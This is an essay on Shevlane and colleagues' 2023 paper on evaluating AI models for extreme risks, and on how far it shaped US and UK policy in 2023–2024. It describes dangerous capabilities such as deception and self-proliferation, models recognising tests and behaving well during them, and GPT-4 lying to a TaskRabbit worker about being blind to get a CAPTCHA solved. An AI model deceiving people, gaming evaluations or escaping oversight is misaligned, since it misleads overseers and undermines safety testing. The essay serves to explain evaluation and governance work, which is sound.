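# Toby Shevlane's 2023 Paper on Model Evaluation and Its Influence on AI Policy, 2023–2024

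## What the 2023 paper proposed and how its influence can be tested

Model evaluation is the empirical testing of an AI model's properties, such as what it can do and how it tends to behave. Developers depend on it because a large model acquires its abilities in training, and some of them surprise the people who built it. By early 2023 researchers had tests for bias, toxicity, truthfulness and the recitation of copyrighted text, but very few for abilities that could help someone cause a catastrophe. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) proposed developing such tests and using the results in decisions about training and releasing models. Over the next 18 months governments and AI companies adopted measures much like those proposed, but it is harder to establish how far the paper brought them about.

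Toby Shevlane, the first author, was then a researcher at Google DeepMind. Shevlane's doctoral thesis, featured on GovAI's profile page *Toby Shevlane*, was about attempts to govern how AI researchers share their work. Shevlane later argued for structured access, in which people use a model through a controlled interface while the developer keeps the model itself. Shevlane has since left DeepMind and co-founded Mantic, a London start-up that builds AI to forecast world events, according to Tech.eu's *Mantic which claims to forecast global events emerges from stealth* (2025).

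Ten of the paper's 21 authors worked at Google DeepMind: Shevlane, Sebastian Farquhar, Mary Phuong, Nahema Marchal, Lewis Ho, Will Hawkins, Been Kim, Iason Gabriel, Vijay Bolina and Allan Dafoe. Jade Leung and Daniel Kokotajlo were at OpenAI and Jack Clark at Anthropic, so staff of three competing companies co-wrote the paper. Paul Christiano came from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit. Ben Garfinkel and Markus Anderljung worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, and Jess Whittlestone at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. The academics were Noam Kolt (Toronto), Shahar Avin (Cambridge), Divya Siddarth (Oxford and the Collective Intelligence Project) and Yoshua Bengio (Université de Montréal and Mila, the Quebec AI institute). Some of these people later took government posts in AI safety.

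### Capability and inclination

Shevlane and colleagues distinguish two kinds of evaluation. A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as finding and exploiting software flaws. An alignment evaluation tests whether a model is inclined to use its capabilities harmfully, regardless of what its users and developers intend. A model that writes working attack code on request has a dangerous capability even if it would never attack anything unprompted.

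Both kinds of test concern extreme risks, which the paper roughly defines as tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in economic or environmental damage, or comparable disruption of the social and political order. The first two measures are fairly firm. The third is looser, since its examples range from war between states to "a significant erosion in the quality of public discourse", which can't be counted the way deaths can.

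The paper's central table names nine dangerous capabilities and describes what each could include.

| Capability | What a model with it could do |
|---|---|
| Cyber-offence | Find and exploit flaws in hardware or software, evade detection, or slip subtle bugs into code it helps to write |
| Deception | Construct believable falsehoods, predict the effect of a lie, keep track of what to withhold, impersonate a human |
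| Persuasion and manipulation | Shift people's beliefs, even towards untrue ones, and talk them into acts they would otherwise refuse |
| Political strategy | Plan how an actor could gain and use political influence in a setting with many other actors |
| Weapons acquisition | Gain access to existing weapons or help to build new ones, including biological weapons |
| Long-horizon planning | Make plans of many dependent steps, adapt them to obstacles, and do so in unfamiliar settings |
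| AI development | Build new AI systems, adapt existing ones to dangerous tasks, or speed up people who do so |
| Situational awareness | Distinguish training, evaluation and deployment, and know facts about itself and its developer |
| Self-proliferation | Break out of its local environment, earn money, buy computing power and run other AI systems |

Most of these capabilities are useful for attack or for gaining influence. Situational awareness is on the list because it would help a misaligned model escape human oversight. The paper lists skill at forecasting world events, which is now Mantic's business, as one sign of political strategy.

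"Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks" joins the two halves of its scheme with a rule of thumb: developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would suffice for extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it is misaligned. A developer therefore cannot dismiss a worrying capability by arguing that its customers are honest or that its model seems well behaved. Those arguments matter only afterwards, when the developer has to show very strong controls against misuse and very strong evidence of alignment before releasing the model. The model also doesn't need every skill required to cause the harm, because users, hired workers or other AI systems could provide a missing one.

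Alignment is harder to test than dangerous capabilities. "Model evaluation for extreme risks" proposes that evaluators check whether a model pursues long-term goals of its own, seeks power, resists shutdown or colludes with other AI systems against human interests, and whether it resists malicious users. But even if a model's answers express no objection to shutdown, it might act differently when given a convincing opportunity to prevent one. The paper therefore recommends testing across many settings, planting temptations, and studying the model's internal workings as well as its behaviour.

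### One model through the workflow

Suppose a developer plans a language model much larger than its last. Before training, the developer tests the previous model and several small experimental ones, and uses the trend to forecast what the large model will be able to do. The forecast goes into a training risk assessment. If the small models get steadily better at finding exploitable flaws in software, the developer can study why the skill emerged, change the data or the training method, or train a smaller model instead. Shevlane and colleagues suggest that, under mature regulation, a risky run might also need approval from an outside auditor or a regulator.

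Once training is under way, the developer repeats the tests at regular intervals and should pause training if a result is worrying enough. Pausing is expensive when it leaves many chips idle. "Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks" recommends keeping other projects ready to use the spare computing power and avoiding firm promises to customers or investors about when a particular model will launch.

"Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks" proposes that several groups test a trained model before its release. The developer's own evaluators know the model best, and some of them could work independently of the team that built it and report directly to the company's leaders. Outside researchers would get access, probably through a programming interface. External auditors would carry out their own evaluation to inform the judgement on whether the model is safe to deploy. Because this testing takes time,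 industry standards or regulation could set a minimum period for it.

If tests find that a model can write working attacks on widely used software, it may well count as highly dangerous under the rule of thumb, even if it shows no sign of launching them unasked. The developer then has to decide, through the deployment risk assessment, whether to release the model and, if so, with what guardrails. It could limit the number of users, withhold web browsing or code execution, forbid customers to retrain the model, or try to remove the skill. It would release the model in stages, as evidence of safety builds up. The developer might need to run tests even before using the model internally, because a coding assistant that inserts subtle bugs could do damage before any customer sees it.

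Evaluation continues after release because users find new ways to prompt a model and developers give it new tools. The developer monitors inputs and outputs, designs new tests based on what it observes, and re-tests the model before any update that could raise the risk. The developer should also be ready to restrict the model further or withdraw it.

The attack-writing result contributes to all four aims that *An early warning system for novel AI risks* (Shevlane, 2023) set out for general readers on DeepMind's website on 25 May 2023. It informs responsible training through the forecast and the decision to pause, and responsible deployment through the limits on release. For transparency, the developer must share the result with rival developers and regulators as an incident report, with outside critics as part of a risk assessment, with scientists as a finding, and with policymakers perhaps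 as a live demonstration. For appropriate security, the developer isolates the model, watches it closely and requires two people to authorise any change to its infrastructure, because a model that can write such attacks is worth stealing and might itself attack the systems it runs on.

The workflow contains no numbers. Shevlane and colleagues briefly mention danger thresholds that tests could track and developers could report, but they set none and do not specify a score at which a developer must stop. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous capability, fixed in advance, that triggers stated precautions. A company that later set one had to get the level from somewhere else.

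### The eight recommendations

The paper closes with four recommendations to the developers of frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or beyond the capabilities of the best existing ones:

- Invest in research on evaluations for extreme risks.
- Write internal policies for conducting these evaluations, reporting the results and responding to them.
- Support outside research, through access to models and in other ways.
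- Educate policymakers and take part in discussions about standards.

Policymakers get four as well:

- Track the development of dangerous capabilities and progress in alignment, possibly through a formal reporting process.
- Invest in the ecosystem for external safety evaluation, and create venues where developers, academics and governments can discuss the tests.
- Mandate external audits of highly capable general-purpose systems, covering both the models and the developers' risk assessments.
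- Build extreme-risk evaluations into the regulation of deployment, and make clear that developers should not deploy models that pose extreme risks.

The list for developers is worded more strongly ("should") than the list for policymakers ("could"). Neither list expressly recommends that a government set up its own testing body. Not all the ideas were new. The recommendation to track capabilities cites a 2021 work by Whittlestone and Clark, two of the paper's own authors, on why and how governments should monitor AI development. The recommendation to invest in outside evaluation cites a proposal that Anthropic had published earlier in 2023.

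### What the tests can miss

Shevlane and colleagues leave two kinds of harm out of scope. The first is structural risks, such as an arms race between states, which depend especially heavily on how AI interacts with social, political and economic forces. Testing a single model reveals little about such risks. The second is harm from models that do important jobs incompetently, which they exclude because they consider existing tests of accuracy and robustness better suited to that problem.

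"Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks" lists six limitations within its chosen scope, although it announces five. Some dangers lie outside the model, such as in tools that others release later. Evaluators may not foresee how a model would cause harm. Some abilities appear only at larger scale, which makes forecasts from small models less reliable. Others go unnoticed in models already in use. For example, GPT-3 was many months old when researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step greatly improved its performance. In 2023 there were few outside auditors. People may also trust the results too much and release a risky model because it passed.

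The remaining difficulty is deceptive alignment, in which a model recognises a test and behaves well during it. The 2023 paper treated this as a possibility. By 2026, evaluators routinely measured whether models recognised tests. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a published account of the model's tests and safeguards, the outside evaluator Apollo Research reported that Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being in an evaluation in 41.1% of samples, against 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort. At maximum effort, Astra's rate was 50.6%. Apollo had only three days for its tests, and concluded that low rates of misbehaviour under these conditions were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a case in which another outside evaluator declined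 to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

A model can recognise a test without cheating on it. Anthropic found much more awareness of being tested in its 2026 model Claude Sonnet 5 than in earlier models, but only modest effects on behaviour so far. Still, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) point out in *EvalDetectBench* that any difference between behaviour in tests and in deployment would undermine results that current safety frameworks rely on.

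The 2023 paper also warns that evaluation can itself cause harm. Published results and test data could help attackers, and news of a rival's progress could tempt a company to cut corners. A developer could also train its model to pass the tests without making it safer, which the paper compares to the Volkswagen emissions scandal.

### What came before May 2023

Several of the tests the paper called for already existed in early form. ARC Evals, the evaluations team at Christiano's organisation, had tested GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude for self-proliferation before their wider release. The team later took the name METR and published a fuller study of the same abilities, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023).

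OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, from March 2023, describes ARC's test of GPT-4. ARC placed the model in a simple program that let it run code, reason in steps and hand work to copies of itself. It then investigated whether such a program, given a cloud server and a little money, could earn more, copy itself and make itself harder to shut down. In one exercise the model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do small jobs, to get a CAPTCHA solved. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, it claimed to have a vision impairment. Overall, ARC found the model ineffective at replicating itself. This was weak reassurance about the released model, because ARC could not fine-tune the model (train it further for the task) and never had access to the final version. OpenAI wrote that a reliable judgement would need both.

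OpenAI had also recruited more than 50 outside experts, starting in August 2022, for red-teaming, which means testing a system by trying to misuse or break it as an adversary would. Some compared GPT-4 with ordinary search engines on questions about nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons. The model shortened the research, in some cases by several hours, but many of its answers were too vague or inaccurate to use. Cybersecurity specialists found that it could explain some software flaws but was poor at building attacks on them. So before the paper appeared, a leading company had tested a model for at least three of the nine listed capabilities, given outsiders access, and published the results.

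The people involved had also been talking to each other. Shevlane and colleagues thank the participants in two February 2023 events, an online discussion of the paper's topic and a one-day workshop on dangerous capability evaluations that Leung organised with Steven Adler and Anne le Roux. They also name 22 people who commented on the work, including Beth Barnes and Hjalmar Wijk, who co-wrote the later METR study with Christiano. The paper gave a common vocabulary and a full plan to work that was already under way.

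### Three grades of evidence

Because of that history, a policy can resemble the paper without having been influenced by it, so it helps to grade the evidence. Influence is documented when the policy text, or a person who helped make the policy, credits or cites the paper. A link is circumstantial when the paper and the policy share authors, advisers or distinctive wording, but nobody credits the paper. A policy is a parallel development when it resembles the paper but can be traced to an earlier or independent source. Different parts of one policy may receive different grades. For example, a company might cite the paper for its list of capabilities but take its rules on pausing from another source.

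Shared wording can be weak evidence of the paper's influence. A mention of red-teaming in a government document doesn't identify a source, since OpenAI was already using the term in March 2023. "Dangerous capability evaluations" was the subject of a workshop three months before the paper's publication, so a policymaker could have picked up even that phrase from any attendee. Repetition of the paper's list of nine capabilities, or of its rule of thumb with the assumption of misuse or misalignment, would be better evidence.

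A citation shows that somebody involved in the drafting knew the paper and thought it worth naming, but not that the decision would have been different without it. Officials often settle on a course first and collect references afterwards, and a paper with authors from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic is a convenient one to cite. To show that the paper changed a decision, one would want drafts from before and after it appeared, or a participant's account of what the alternative had been. The lack of a citation is weak evidence that the paper had no influence, because voluntary commitments and summit declarations seldom carry references.

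Any influence the paper had may not be Shevlane's alone. He is listed first, which usually means he led the work, but not that every idea in it was his. Leung had helped to organise the February workshop, Christiano's organisation had run the tests on GPT-4 and Claude, and Whittlestone and Clark had proposed government monitoring two years earlier. Each of them could reach companies and officials without going through Shevlane or the paper. If a policy at Anthropic resembles the paper, Clark may have taken the idea from the paper to the company or the other way round, and the resemblance alone doesn't show which.

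## The White House voluntary commitments of July 2023

On 21 July 2023, two months after the paper appeared, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the Biden administration about how they would develop AI. Thirteen of the paper's 21 authors worked for Google, OpenAI or Anthropic, so if the paper influenced any policy that summer, it probably influenced these commitments.

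In the July text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, commitments about particular models apply only to generative models more powerful overall than any then released, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. Eight more companies joined on 12 September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The September version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, instead covers any model more powerful than the signatory's own best. A company well behind the frontier therefore took on duties that the July wording would not have imposed.

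The commitments were not binding. The companies said they intended to keep them until regulation covered substantially the same issues. Biden said that day that managing the risk would require "some new laws, regulations, and oversight" (White House, *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). His chief of staff, Jeff Zients, told NPR that the government would use every means it had to enforce the commitments, but Michigan Public (2023) reported that it had no exact plan for doing so.

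### The promises and the paper side by side

| What the companies promised | Nearest counterpart in the paper |
|---|---|
| 1. Red-team models, internally and with outside experts | Dangerous capability evaluations by the developer, outside researchers and auditors |
| 2. Share information about risks and dangerous capabilities with other companies and governments | Incident reports, and venues for discussing the tests |
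| 3. Protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model | Security against insiders, outsiders and the model itself |
| 4. Reward outsiders who report flaws | Access for outside researchers, but no rewards |
| 5. Help users recognise AI-generated audio and images, for instance through watermarks | None |
| 6. Publish reports on capabilities, limitations and safety tests | Reports of evaluation results and risk assessments |
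| 7. Prioritise research on bias, discrimination and privacy | None |
| 8. Build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer | None |

The closest match is in the first row. The companies agreed to give significant attention to five areas when red-teaming: biological, chemical and radiological weapons; cyber capabilities; tool use and interaction between systems; models' capacity to copy themselves; and societal risks such as bias. Three of these correspond to capabilities on the paper's list of nine: weapons acquisition, cyber-offence and self-proliferation. In the paper, tool use is a condition of testing, because evaluators should study a model both with and without its tools. The July list omits deception, persuasion and manipulation, political strategy, long-horizon planning, AI development and situational awareness.

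The three shared entries also match what OpenAI and its outside testers had examined in GPT-4 before its release in March 2023. A company that listed what it already tested would have arrived at the same three. The wording is some evidence for this explanation, because the commitments use "self-replicate" and OpenAI had also written of replication when it described ARC's test, while Shevlane and colleagues prefer "self-proliferation".

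The paper is more specific about information sharing than the commitments are. The companies promised to set up or join a forum for exchanging findings, including those about "dangerous or emergent capabilities", but agreed no trigger or deadline for reporting them. Shevlane and colleagues sketch a policy in which developers promptly tell each other about unexpected or important alignment problems, report a dangerous capability once it passes a threshold, and withhold further details until deployment. The delay is meant to stop rivals from learning how far ahead a competitor is.

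The companies promised to limit access to unreleased weights to staff whose jobs require it, to store the weights securely, and to run a programme for detecting insider threats. These are precautions against theft. The paper recommends such precautions too, but it also recommends protection against the model itself, which the July commitments don't mention.

The commitments and the paper are closer on public reporting. The companies agreed to publish the safety evaluations they conduct on each significant new model within scope, including tests for dangerous capabilities "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose". That caveat resembles the paper's warning that published results could help attackers, but company lawyers would ask for such an exception regardless of the paper.

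### What the companies did not promise

The commitments leave out alignment evaluation, one of the two kinds of evaluation the paper proposes. The closest pledge is to advance research on interpretability, the study of how a model internally arrives at its outputs, but it does not commit the companies to act on the findings.

Unlike the tests in the paper's workflow, the promised red-teaming applies only to "major public releases", so a company could find something alarming during training and carry on without breaking its commitment. The text also doesn't tie release decisions to test results, so a signatory could run every promised test and release the model whatever it found. *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, an analysis by Ee and O'Brien on GovAI's website, noted that the text does not specify whether senior staff must see red-team results before approving a release, or whether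 outside experts would test the final version of a model or an earlier one.

The commitments also lack mandatory external audits, though a voluntary agreement could hardly have imposed them. The companies could still have promised to accept an independent body's judgement, but they promised only to draw on independent experts in their red-teaming. This lets each company choose the experts and decide what to do with their advice.

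These omissions only somewhat weaken the case that the drafters used the paper as a template. Companies negotiating their own obligations had good reason to drop the most demanding recommendations, such as pausing training, even if all the negotiators had read the paper.

### How the administration and the companies wrote the text

Much of the agenda predates the paper. On the evening of 3 May 2023, a senior official told reporters that red-teaming had been "very successful in cybersecurity" and that the administration was working to adapt it for large language models (White House, *Background Press Call on New Artificial Intelligence Announcements*, 2023). This is direct evidence that red-teaming, the method at the centre of the first commitment, had an origin separate from the paper.

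The next day Vice President Harris and senior officials met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sundar Pichai of Google. The White House (2023) readout lists three main topics: openness about AI systems, the ability to evaluate their safety, and their security against attack. The July commitments address all three. The administration also announced that seven developers would open their models to public testing by thousands of people at DEF CON, a hacker convention held that August. According to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New Actions to Promote Responsible AI Innovation* (2023), the testers would compare the models with the administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and AI Risk Management Framework. In the same announcement, the administration said that government cybersecurity experts were already helping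 leading companies protect their models.

Altman used the paper's central term at the Senate hearing of 16 May, nine days before the paper came out. He proposed safety standards based on dangerous capability evaluations, gave self-replication as an example, and called for independent audits, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Oversight of AI* (2023).

The fullest account of the drafting is *The Man Behind Biden’s Sweeping AI Order*, a profile of Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff who led the work. At the May meeting, officials told the four chief executives to return within a month with ideas for rules. Reed's office then worked with the companies to draft a document they might accept. When critics called the result toothless, officials replied that it was what was possible in a month. Ben Buchanan, the White House's special adviser on AI, gave a similar account on a podcast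 by the Washington AI Network (2024) and credited civil society with the idea of publishing a report on each model. Shevlane and colleagues had pointed to earlier work on such reports, known as model cards.

Reed's own concerns help explain the parts of the commitments that have no counterpart in the paper. He told his interviewer that voice cloning kept him up at night, and the fifth commitment is about telling real recordings from artificial ones. He had also supervised the AI Bill of Rights, with its emphasis on discrimination. Ee and O'Brien explain the weapons and cyber entries by pointing to warnings from US cybersecurity officials and to a bipartisan Senate bill on AI and biological weapons.

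The paper could still have influenced the commitments, since it appeared three weeks into the month that the companies had been given, when their staff were presumably deciding what to offer. Three of the four companies at the May meeting employed co-authors, and the fourth, Microsoft, employed Eric Horvitz, who is thanked in the paper for comments. Horvitz also sat on the president's council of science advisers, which discussed AI at two meetings before the administration drafted its later executive order, according to Fortune (2023). The paper could therefore have reached the people writing the policy through several people, but neither Reed's account nor Buchanan's shows that it did. The companies and the White House negotiated in private, a process that one critic, quoted in the Macau Daily Times' *Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other tech firms agree to AI safeguards*, called "a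 closed-door deliberation with corporate actors". Without the drafts, it is impossible to tell which company proposed which clause, or why.

### Co-authors in the policy debate

Several of the paper's co-authors, including Markus Anderljung and Jade Leung, also helped to write *Frontier AI Regulation (2023)*, which came out in July. It proposed, as a minimum standard, risk assessments informed by "evaluations of dangerous capabilities and controllability". Controllability is close to alignment as the earlier paper uses the term, so these co-authors were asking for more that month than the companies promised.

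Yoshua Bengio told a Senate subcommittee on 25 July that AI capabilities had grown "often in surprising ways" (*Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, 2023), which is also the paper's starting point. The hearing took place four days after the White House announcement, so his testimony can't have shaped the July text and could have affected only what came later. Bengio thanked another co-author, Noam Kolt, for feedback in his statement to a Senate forum on 6 December (*Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, 2023), but Biden had signed the executive order by then.

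### Executive Order 14110

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It required developers of the most powerful models to give the government their safety test results. Fortune (2023) reported that the order used the Defense Production Act, which made this requirement legally binding. Buchanan said on the Washington AI Network podcast that the order compelled companies to hand over much more detailed information than they had promised to publish, but did not limit what they could develop. The order was the nearest the United States came to the formal reporting process for extreme-risk evaluations that the paper had suggested.

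The order's immediate source was the voluntary commitments. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024), which also announced that Apple had joined the commitments, states that the order built on them. Until the government issued guidance on red-teaming, the order required companies to report any results they had on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of tools to influence events, and self-replication. These are four of the five items on the July list. The requirement left out the fifth, societal risks, and added none of the paper's other six capabilities.

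The order came closer to the paper in one place, its definition of covered models, which included those that could evade human control or oversight through deception. The paper discusses this danger at length, and the July text never mentions it. But the worry was common in AI safety research well before 2023, and the paper cites earlier work on it. The order also provisionally applied its reporting duty to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, a figure that does not appear in the paper.

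Accounts of the order's preparation mention many influences. ABC News' *How Obama helped President Biden draft the AI executive order* (2023) describes Obama's meetings with AI companies, academics and advocates, and says the departments of Commerce and Homeland Security led on national security proposals. Like the profile of Reed, it does not mention the paper.

Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, ending the duty to report after less than 15 months. His party's platform had promised the revocation, as a discussion with Buchanan in CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024) noted. Buchanan also said in that discussion that the G7's code of conduct for AI developers drew heavily on the White House commitments. The US government later returned to a voluntary arrangement. In August 2026, Schwartz and Palazzolo reported in The Information that the Trump administration had completed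 a procedure for companies to submit models to the government before release. SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) quotes Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, who called the secrecy around the procedure "baffling".

### How strong is the link?

The paper has no documented influence on the July commitments. The text of the commitments cites no sources, and the officials who described its drafting credited the companies and civil society. Red-teaming, the protection of weights, watermarking and the work on bias are best graded as parallel development, because each had a visible source in cybersecurity practice or in the administration's earlier work. The three capabilities shared by the paper and the commitments get the same grade, since OpenAI had tested for them before the paper existed.

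Circumstantial evidence links the paper to the promises to share information about dangerous capabilities and to publish the results of tests for them. The promises match the paper's recommendations, and colleagues of its authors helped negotiate them. But Altman's testimony shows that at least one signatory was already using the same language. The commitments' influence on Executive Order 14110 is documented, so the order's link to the paper is circumstantial at best and mostly indirect.

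## The UK taskforce, the Bletchley summit and the AI Safety Institutes

The British government's work on model testing grew out of the Foundation Model Taskforce, a project to help the country build and use AI. The government announced the taskforce in March 2023 and committed £100 million to it on 24 April, a month before Shevlane's paper came out. The published paper therefore played no part in the taskforce's creation, but it could have affected what the taskforce did next.

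The UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt* set out the original plans for the taskforce. Ministers wanted "sovereign" national capabilities in large AI models, wide adoption across the economy and better public services. The taskforce would spend the £100 million on infrastructure and public procurement, and ministers expected the first pilots in public services within six months. They also wanted it to work with industry on making models safe and reliable, but the plans did not mention testing models for dangerous capabilities.

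### From building AI to testing it

Ian Hogarth, a technology entrepreneur, took over as chair of the taskforce in June. In the UK government's announcement, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, Hogarth linked the job to the coming summit on AI safety, and the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, spoke of leadership in both AI safety and AI development. By 7 September, safety testing had become the taskforce's main work. That day it took the name Frontier AI Taskforce and published its first progress report, which defined its mission as building a research team inside government that could evaluate the risks of the most advanced models (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023). Hogarth's examples were a model that could write software well enough to increase cybersecurity threats and one that could model biology well enough to increase biosecurity threats. He wanted a neutral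 third party to develop the tests, because otherwise AI companies would be "marking their own homework".

When Hogarth arrived, the responsible department employed one researcher with experience of frontier AI. Eleven weeks later, the taskforce's researchers had 50 years of such experience between them. By 30 October they had 150 years, and Hogarth (2023) listed 11 partner organisations working on biosecurity, cybersecurity and deceptive behaviour.

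The taskforce also needed models to test. Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI had promised it "deep model access", and the taskforce was arranging computing power for fine-tuning and interpretability research. The progress report doesn't define "deep". Shevlane and colleagues wrote that a developer's own staff have deeper access to a model than a programming interface allows, and the British researchers apparently hoped for access closer to what staff have. But they depended on the companies' promise and had no legal power to enforce it.

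The taskforce changed direction between late April and early September, and the paper appeared in late May, so the timing is consistent with the paper having influenced the change, but it fits other explanations equally well. One of the taskforce's first partners was ARC Evals, which had tested GPT-4 and Claude before the paper existed. Another was the security firm Trail of Bits, where Heidy Khlaaf led the work. Khlaaf had earlier run the safety evaluation of OpenAI's coding model Codex, and Shevlane and colleagues cite a 2022 publication of Khlaaf's on risk assessment. The taskforce could therefore have got some of the paper's ideas directly from the paper's sources. Hogarth also credited a researcher within the department, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had joined in April, with having "materially influenced" Britain's investment in frontier AI safety.

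The British government went beyond the paper's recommendations to policymakers by hiring its own evaluators, but it had not yet required audits, which the paper recommended.

### The guide for AI companies

Before the summit, the government asked the leading AI companies to publish their safety policies. On 27 October it issued *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a guide to what such policies might contain. This is the British document closest to the paper. It describes nine processes, from model evaluation to the auditing of training data, and presents them as options. The government stressed that it was not mandating any combination of them.

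| Subject | Shevlane and colleagues, May 2023 | UK government, October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| What to test for | Dangerous capabilities and alignment | Dangerous capabilities, controllability, societal harms and system security |
| Before training | Test earlier and smaller models, and forecast the results for the new one | Test earlier or similar models to learn how dangerous capabilities grow with size |
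| During training | Test at regular intervals, and pause or adjust if necessary | Test at several checkpoints, and use the results to decide whether to pause or adjust |
| Before release | Tests by the developer, outside researchers and auditors | Extensive tests, including by independent outsiders |
| After release | Monitor, re-test before risky updates, restrict or withdraw | Re-test regularly and after major updates, limit access or roll back |
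| Thresholds | Mentioned briefly, with no levels set | Companies set them in advance and commit to precautions at each |

One passage in the government's guide is worded much like Shevlane and colleagues' paper. The government describes controllability problems as models' "propensities to apply their capabilities" in ways that neither users nor developers want, and notes in a footnote that controllability is sometimes called alignment. Shevlane and colleagues define alignment evaluation as a test of whether a model has "the propensity to harmfully apply its capabilities". Both texts separate what a model can do from what it tends to do.

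The word "controllability" suggests that the drafters may have taken this distinction from *Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 paper that used the same pair of terms in the same order. Anderljung, Leung and several other co-authors of the May paper also helped to write the July one, so ideas from the May paper could have reached the government even if no one there had read it.

The footnotes give some support to that route. Of the seven, one cites *Frontier AI Regulation* and none cites Shevlane's paper. But the government cites *Frontier AI Regulation* in the section on training data, for the point that some data can strengthen a model's dangerous capabilities. The footnote shows that the drafters knew the July paper, but not where they found their scheme for evaluations.

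The list of capabilities to test also differs. The government names offensive cyber capabilities, deception and manipulation, and help with biological, chemical or radiological weapons. It also names "autonomous replication and adaptation", meaning a model's ability to copy itself to other computers and run there. These cover five of the paper's nine capabilities. The White House commitments covered three, leaving out deception and persuasion. The government's list omits political strategy, long-horizon planning, AI development and situational awareness, though the government notes that it is not exhaustive.

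The guide lists replication under controllability, even though it defines replication as a capability and controllability as a matter of propensities. Someone drafting from the paper's table would probably have kept replication among the dangerous capabilities. The phrase comes from ARC Evals. The Frontier AI Taskforce had used it in September, in quotation marks, for what ARC Evals tested in models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

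ARC's experience may also explain the guide's detailed advice about outside evaluators. The government recommends that companies let evaluators fine-tune a model, test versions without safety measures and study families of related models, and that companies give them enough time to work. ARC had not been able to fine-tune GPT-4 when it tested the model, and the government thanks ARC, among others, for contributing to the guide. Shevlane and colleagues also discuss fine-tuning and time for testing, but ARC could have raised both issues from its own experience.

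The government traces six of the guide's nine processes, including evaluation and red-teaming, to the White House commitments that leading companies made in July 2023. The guide goes beyond those commitments by having companies test a model's predecessors before training starts, the model itself during training, and the model again once the public is using it. The paper is a plausible source for that sequence, since it sets out the same stages in the same order and attaches similar decisions to them.

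Shevlane's paper is a much less likely source for the guide's first process, "responsible capability scaling". The government recommends that companies set risk thresholds in advance and define them by observations specific enough that different observers would agree on whether a model had crossed one. It suggests setting some thresholds deliberately low, so that precautions are in place before a model reaches the dangerous level. If the precautions are not ready, the company should be prepared to pause development or deployment. Shevlane and colleagues also recommend pausing in response to "sufficiently concerning" results, but they leave the developer to decide what those are.

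### The citation in the summit's discussion paper

Officials also prepared background papers for the summit, including *Frontier AI*, the UK government's discussion paper on capabilities and risks. *Frontier AI* describes safety testing as ad hoc, with no established standards or engineering practice. It warns that AI systems are likely to fail in new ways after release, in situations that earlier evaluations did not cover, and cites the "Limitations and Hazards" section of Shevlane's May paper in support.

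The discussion paper draws on the May paper's account of what evaluations miss, but does not cite it for its main proposals, even where these would have been relevant. On outside assurance of models, for example, the discussion paper observes that governments had little capacity and refers readers to a 2021 British report on AI assurance. It also cites Shevlane's earlier work on structured access, a few lines after citing the May paper.

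Two other passages resemble the May paper without crediting it. Discussing how people might lose control of AI, the officials write that a system would need both the disposition to reduce human control and the capabilities to succeed. They also name "political strategy, weapons design, or self-improvement" as areas where future systems might surpass human experts. Political strategy is an unusual item, and it is on the May paper's list of nine. The division into disposition and capability is weaker evidence of influence, because it was common in writing on AI risk and the discussion paper cites other authors on why an AI system might have such a disposition.

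The Government Office for Science consulted more than 50 experts between April and September 2023 for *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*, the longest annex to the UK government's discussion paper. They included Shahar Avin and Lewis Ho, who co-wrote Shevlane's May paper, but the annex's 189 references do not include that paper. The annex does mention that future models might be able to distinguish testing from deployment, which the May paper lists under situational awareness, but it cites research by Berglund and colleagues from later in 2023. Consulting a co-author therefore did not reliably lead to a citation, and officials could find the paper's topics in other research.

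### The summit and the institutes

The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. According to a ministerial statement published by the UK Parliament, the government's aims included finding areas for joint research on "evaluating model capabilities" and developing new standards.

On the second day of the summit, leaders from ten countries and the European Union met executives from companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), they agreed that developers should assess new models rigorously before and after deployment, including for potentially harmful capabilities. Governments accepted an "increasing role" in seeing that outsiders also evaluate the models, particularly where the models could threaten national security or public safety or cause serious harm to society. Governments also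 planned to build their own testing capacity and to share results where they safely could.

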